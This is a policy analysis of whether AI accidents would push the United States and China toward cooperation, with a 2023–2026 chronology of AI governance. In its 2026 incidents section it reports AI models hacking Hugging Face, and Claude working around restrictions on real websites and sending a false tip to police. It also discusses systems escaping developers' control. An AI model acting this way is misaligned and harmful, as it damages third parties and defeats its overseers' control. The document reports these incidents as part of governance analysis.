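An accident can also show how powerful a technology is. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States responded by spending more on science and rockets, and Congress created NASA within a year. An AI system that disabled a power grid by accident would show military planners what they could do on purpose with a similar system, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed Moscow and Washington what nuclear weapons could do.

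For the 5 per cent government, this effect could easily cancel the new fear. The accident raised its estimate of the chance of doom to 14 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which it preferred a mutual pause. But that threshold rises with the value of winning. If the accident also made winning seem 42 per cent more valuable, the threshold would rise to about 14 per cent too, and the government would have no more reason to pause than to race.

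Public alarm can also lead to rules about something other than what caused it. AI Impacts gives the example of mad cow disease, which British cattle caught from feed made with meat and bone. People began to develop the disease in the mid-1990s. It had nothing to do with genetically modified crops, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition to such crops rose by double digits in many European countries. Supermarkets removed them, and national bans led to an unofficial moratorium in the European Union. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, added to the opposition even though it harmed nobody.

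The same could happen with AI. After a crash caused by trading systems, governments might restrict automated trading but not the training of more powerful models. A disease designed with AI might lead to controls on laboratories and on models that anyone can download. Those rules could be worthwhile, but they would do little to prevent a company or an army from losing control of its own internal AI systems.

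### Crises that led to agreements, and one that did not

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, makes the most detailed case that a crisis could bring international cooperation on AI. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding rules almost impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models and training methods. A crisis could change this by forcing quick decisions and weakening the groups that usually block them.

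They do not claim that crises are desirable or that they reliably produce good rules. The Chatham House paper compares three earlier ones:

| Crisis | Harm | Cause | Institutions available | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bank failures and frozen credit in all major economies | Well understood | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks |
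| WannaCry computer attack, 2017 | More than 200,000 infected computers in 100 countries within a day | A known software flaw | National cyber agencies, but no international body in charge | Clearer norms against attacking hospitals, but few new rules |
| COVID-19 pandemic | More than 7 million recorded deaths | Disputed origin | World Health Organization, without power to enforce its advice | An agreement with few binding duties |

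Of the three cases, COVID-19 killed by far the most people but did little to improve cooperation, so the scale of a disaster doesn't determine the response. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that agreement is most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm affects all major powers about equally, people already trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions exist. Three cases, chosen for their variety, cannot show which condition matters most. Some conditions are also hard to judge in advance, because people may later dispute a cause that seemed clear at first.

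In the game theory, it matters whether an accident harms both countries equally. If it hurts only one, the other may learn less from it or see a chance to get ahead. If it hurts both, each has reason to think the other has become more afraid. But neither government could tell from the harm alone what the other believes, so they would still need to talk.

Governments might find a narrow accident easier to respond to, but they might learn less from it about superintelligence. Wilkinson and colleagues think that narrow, technical crises in fields such as finance and health care may allow faster cooperation, because technical experts and the field's institutions have more influence over the response. Central banks could respond quickly to a financial crash caused by AI, but no comparable international body could take charge of a system that had copied itself onto computers around the world.

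To prepare for a crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led draft existed years before governments were ready to adopt it. A draft for AI would need three features:

1. Governments would settle its main duties and wording in advance.
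2. It would consist of separate parts, so that they could adopt the ones that fitted the crisis.
3. It would rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible.

They also want governments to agree on which risks are unacceptable, give AI safety institutes authority to act in an emergency, and set up private channels between leaders. Companies would prepare ways to shut down models and share information about failures. Officials would plan how to explain an accident to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong party.

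The Kigali comparison gives reason to hope that countries could agree quickly, but less reason to hope that rivals would agree. Governments were amending the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that had worked for decades, and no country expected hydrofluorocarbons to give it military dominance. A draft agreement on AI could save months of negotiation, but it could not make the United States give up a lead or China accept inspectors. It would be most useful for smaller steps that both countries could accept soon after an accident, such as reporting and joint investigation.

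### Acting without proof of harm

Some researchers don't think cooperation requires a disaster. They argue that oil spills and unsafe drugs mostly hurt people other than political leaders, while an AI that escaped control would threaten the leaders themselves. They also note that governments took the atomic bomb seriously before anyone had seen one explode. But those governments responded by trying to build one, so the example also counts against their argument.

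Casper and colleagues object to making regulation wait for proof of harm. They cite California Governor Gavin Newsom, who said when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". They reply that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and unprecedented dangers have no record. Tobacco and oil companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation.

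Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by forbidding them to release a dangerous model. Process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

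They list 15 such measures, including protection for whistleblowers and records of how much computing power developers use. As of February 2025, China had fully adopted three and the United States one. Neither country required AI developers to report serious incidents, although California has required this since January 2026. Without such reports, a government may struggle to trace an accident to AI, and its rival may never learn what happened.

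Some arguments for waiting for more evidence are made in good faith. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from AGI because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to base policy on such guesses. Other scholars say governments should adopt rules that are hard to reverse only when the evidence of a risk is strong.

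Early rules can also do harm. European restrictions kept farmers from growing genetically modified crops although nobody had shown that the crops were dangerous. A limit on computing power could stop a harmless medical model and miss a dangerous one that a developer had trained more efficiently. Expensive requirements could drive out small companies and leave fewer companies in control of the technology. If governments imposed a long pause and no danger appeared, people might be less willing to believe the next warning.

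Casper and colleagues consider the burden of extra paperwork negligible compared with the dangers of AI. This is more plausible for a registration form than for outside testing, which takes time and may expose trade secrets. They also admit that evidence from process rules could lead to stricter rules, but think this would be good if the evidence justified it.

Another advantage of process rules is that either rival can adopt them without waiting for the other. An American duty to report AI accidents would help the United States even if China refused to adopt one, while an American limit on training would leave Chinese developers free to catch up.

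## What governments did before any AI catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, no AI accident had caused mass deaths or comparable damage, so the years since 2023 test the claim that governments act only after a disaster. Governments did a good deal in that time, but much of it was issuing statements that nobody can enforce. The table separates these statements from binding laws and orders.

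| Date | Act or statement | Who made it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Rules for public generative AI services | China | Yes |
| October 2023 | Order to report very large training runs | United States | Yes, until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including both rivals, and the EU | No |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | United States and China | No |
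| August 2026 | Powers to inspect, restrict and fine | European Union | Yes |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | No |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies | No |
| November 2026 | Tighter limits on China's access to AI chips | United States | Yes, but they restrain China |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | United States and China, by the American account | No |

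### From Bletchley to Lima

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not require them to do anything. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China made a voluntary agreement with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

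Both governments had already made binding rules at home. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules deal mostly with what chatbots tell people, and they exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 made American developers report training runs of more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests, but it did not limit what they could build.

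Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start talks on AI. Their officials met only once while Biden was in office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies came closer to promising restraint than any government had. They included China's Zhipu as well as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each promised to set its own limit on tolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that limit. But nobody can punish a company that ignores its limit.

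At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. As with the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the two countries gave up something that neither had built its forces around. The United States had adopted the same policy for its own weapons in 2022, and neither country was known to want a machine that could launch missiles by itself. Neither has any way to check that the other is keeping the promise.

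### The American turn and the European law

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI that China signed. Vice President Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The White House's July plan made winning the AI race official policy, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

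China presented itself as the more cooperative power. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China offered the organisation to developing countries as a way to share the technology, so its founding is weak evidence about whether China would limit its own most powerful systems.

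The European Union passed the most far-reaching AI law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, published by The Next Web that month, describes these powers.

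The EU AI Act is a binding law with real penalties, and it was adopted without a prior AI disaster. It also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. But it exempts systems built only for military or national security purposes, so it does not cover the military competition that governments fear most. Europe had few leading AI developers, so it could regulate them without giving up a lead over a rival. The gene-splicing rules and the Montreal Protocol also did not require giving up such a lead.

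### What caused alarm in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

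No government had ordered Anthropic to hold the model back, and the restriction did not last long. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

That summer, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, later told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They fought off the attack with an open model from China. Roytburg reports that Delangue sees the greater danger in a few companies and countries controlling the technology, which is the opposite of the lesson drawn by people who want tighter control.

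On 9 October, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in its own systems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the harm minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

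These incidents did too little harm to count as catastrophes, but AI systems had left the places where their developers meant to keep them and acted on other people's computers. European officials responded under existing law. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the first investigations may show whether the Act applies to a system that escapes before its developer sells it.

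### Calls for a slower pace

In July, staff of AI companies also called for developers to pace their work, an idea that Fudenberg and Koh examine in their model. On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, told the Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules.

Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed three steps. Governments would first make small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. If that is true, at least one company can slow down without falling behind its competitors, which weakens the excuse that competition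 makes restraint impossible.

The two executives had commercial reasons to prefer this kind of regulation, since large, well-funded companies could most easily meet requirements for extensive testing and verification, while developers of free models might struggle. Pakistan's representative, whose country had joined China's new organisation, warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as a criticism of American chip controls and of any system that favours a few top companies.

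### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president in nearly nine years. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with moving talks on AI into a more pragmatic framework. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, was less impressed, pointing out that the leaders had signed nothing on AI.

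The talks became more concrete in September. Over the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry described part of the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. A Xinhua report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the wider economic consultations as candid and constructive.

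In public, Trump rejected new rules. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). But a few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

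The White House then published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, or SI | AI |
| The dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
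| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Limits on development | None | None |

The two governments' texts are almost identical in substance. Each government publicly committed itself to the same two things, so neither can easily claim later that the other invented them. The texts use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the term is not evidence that the two leaders agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

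Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set a limit on the talks almost at once. He wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could matter as much for AI as the new channel, because officers might mistake an AI accident for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts valued the working groups, which might keep disputes from escalating, though the summit brought no major breakthrough.

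### Who would send an alert, and when

The idea of the channel draws partly on the Moscow hotline of 1963, and some people have called it a red telephone. But the governments had published almost nothing about how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody outside the governments knew which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had publicly answered these questions, named the people who would staff the channel, or explained what would happen after an alert.

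The nuclear accident convention of 1986 has a clear trigger, a release of radioactive material that could endanger another country. AI has no equally obvious threshold. Governments could require an alert in several situations:

- A system copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control.
- A system attacks a network in the other country without orders.
- A test reveals a dangerous ability that the other country's systems may soon have too.

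A reporting rule limited to cross-border attacks would cover the fewest incidents. It would have missed the hacking of Hugging Face unless Chinese users were also harmed. A rule that covered dangerous AI abilities would give more useful warnings, but each alert would show a rival how advanced the sender's AI was. Governments would therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent about the incidents most worth reporting.

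An alert also depends on somebody noticing the incident. Philadelphia's police complained that two months had passed before Anthropic detected and reported the false tip. A line between Washington and Beijing could not have carried the news any sooner. Such a line would work better if both countries required their companies to report serious incidents quickly.

On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat larger role for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agreed tests could lead each government to rate its own engineers and its rival's more similarly. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury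 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the plan contained no commitment to slow development.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, and both leaders talked about AI there. But neither government appears to have published an account of a separate expert session, including who attended and what they exchanged.

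### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and briefly hugging. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge. That assurance is a weak basis for cooperation on AI risk, which may outlast both leaders, because, as Jervis argued, leaders cannot bind their successors.

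The Chinese and American accounts of what Xi and Trump agreed on AI do not match. China's account is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, republished under the name of Xiong (2026). In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The report mentions no agreement on military AI and no new safety rules.

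Bessent gave the American account the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described the agreement in two ways, saying in one version that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

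An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles within seconds would probably break the broader rule but not the narrower one. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves a thousand of them with a single click. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

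If both governments were sincere, the agreement would go further than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be harder to keep. An army that lets software choose targets can act faster than one that waits for people to choose them, so each side would be tempted to cheat in a war, and neither could see whether the other was cheating. The Soviet Union secretly broke its promise not to develop biological weapons under similar conditions.

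Trump also made a broader claim, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's report does not mention this, and neither does Reuters' account of Bessent's interview. Without a text or Chinese confirmation, the remark more likely reflects Trump's mood than an agreement.

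Trump had been less flexible in front of the other leaders that day, telling them that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for coordination. Trump's position is compatible with a private arrangement between the two governments, but it conflicts with the international rules that Xi had called for at a conference in Shanghai in July.

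### Competition in the same months

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best China could buy, and buying it required a licence. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to China's effort to build its own chips.

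Supporters can defend the restrictions as a safety measure, because a longer lead would give American companies more time for precautions. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. This argument for winning the race gives China little reason to slow down. The restrictions could also leave China behind and frustrated, with more reason to cut corners on safety.

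The two governments were also arguing over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In a spring 2026 memo, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, as Axios noted during the Beijing visit in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies made a similar charge against six named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

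The dispute makes cooperation harder because American officials who believe that China copies every advance have reason to keep new models and methods secret. Sharing test results, or agreeing to a pause that each side could check, would require some openness about what the models can do. But if distillation does let Chinese companies follow closely behind, American developers partly set the pace of both countries, and a slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat.

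### Warnings from Beijing, New York and Paris

China's leaders may be more worried about AI risk than American officials assume. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative publication.

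The Party uses *Qiushi* to instruct its own officials, so it would be an odd place to exaggerate the danger of AI just to trick Americans into slowing down. The essay isn't a policy, but China's economic planning agency also announced that month that it would speed up a law on AI and set safety standards covering a system's whole life. Anyone in Washington can read both statements, which makes them better evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously than a remark in a private meeting would be. They don't show whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI more than losing the race.

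Other governments sought a wider agreement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's November report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

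Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks, backed by independent oversight. The US government had already rejected the idea, and both efforts depended on the United States and China, which had the most to give up.

### Restraint, or only communication

None of the agreements between Washington and Beijing required either to delay, shrink or cancel any AI project. Keeping a human role in military decisions would limit how armies use AI, but China's account of the meeting omits this and neither government has explained how it would work. The dialogue and the channel are ways for the two governments to communicate. Washington's chip curbs are binding, but they restrict China rather than the United States.

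Communication can still make restraint more likely later. In a stag hunt, each side needs to know how worried the other is, and regular meetings between experts could help them find out. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, urges Washington and Beijing to form "a habit of talking". It also notes that the September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. But talking does not lower T, the payoff for racing while the other side pauses. Trump's and Bessent's statements suggest that American leaders still valued a lead more than a mutual pause.

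Governments did take some action on AI before any disaster. The European Union passed a law with penalties, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other of incidents. The incidents of 2026 may have encouraged such action. The American proposal came a few months after the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected users and soon after the attack on Hugging Face. But the timing does not prove that these events caused it, since Washington and Beijing had first agreed to talk in 2023, and the European law was older still.

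Nothing between 2023 and 2026 contradicts the narrower claim that rivals will not limit their own most valuable work until something terrible happens. The measures the two countries accepted resemble the hotline and the duty to report nuclear accidents, which were also the least demanding measures available to the governments that adopted them. Rules may also be easy to reverse when no disaster has made them popular. Biden's order only asked companies for information, and the next president still revoked it on his first afternoon in office.

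Three years is also a short time in which to judge whether the two governments can cooperate without a catastrophe. Congress worked on oil spills for 14 years before the *Exxon Valdez*, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first prediction that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Governments may not have that long to act on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could start putting the promised incident channel into practice by naming the offices that run it, publishing what triggers an alert and sending a test message.
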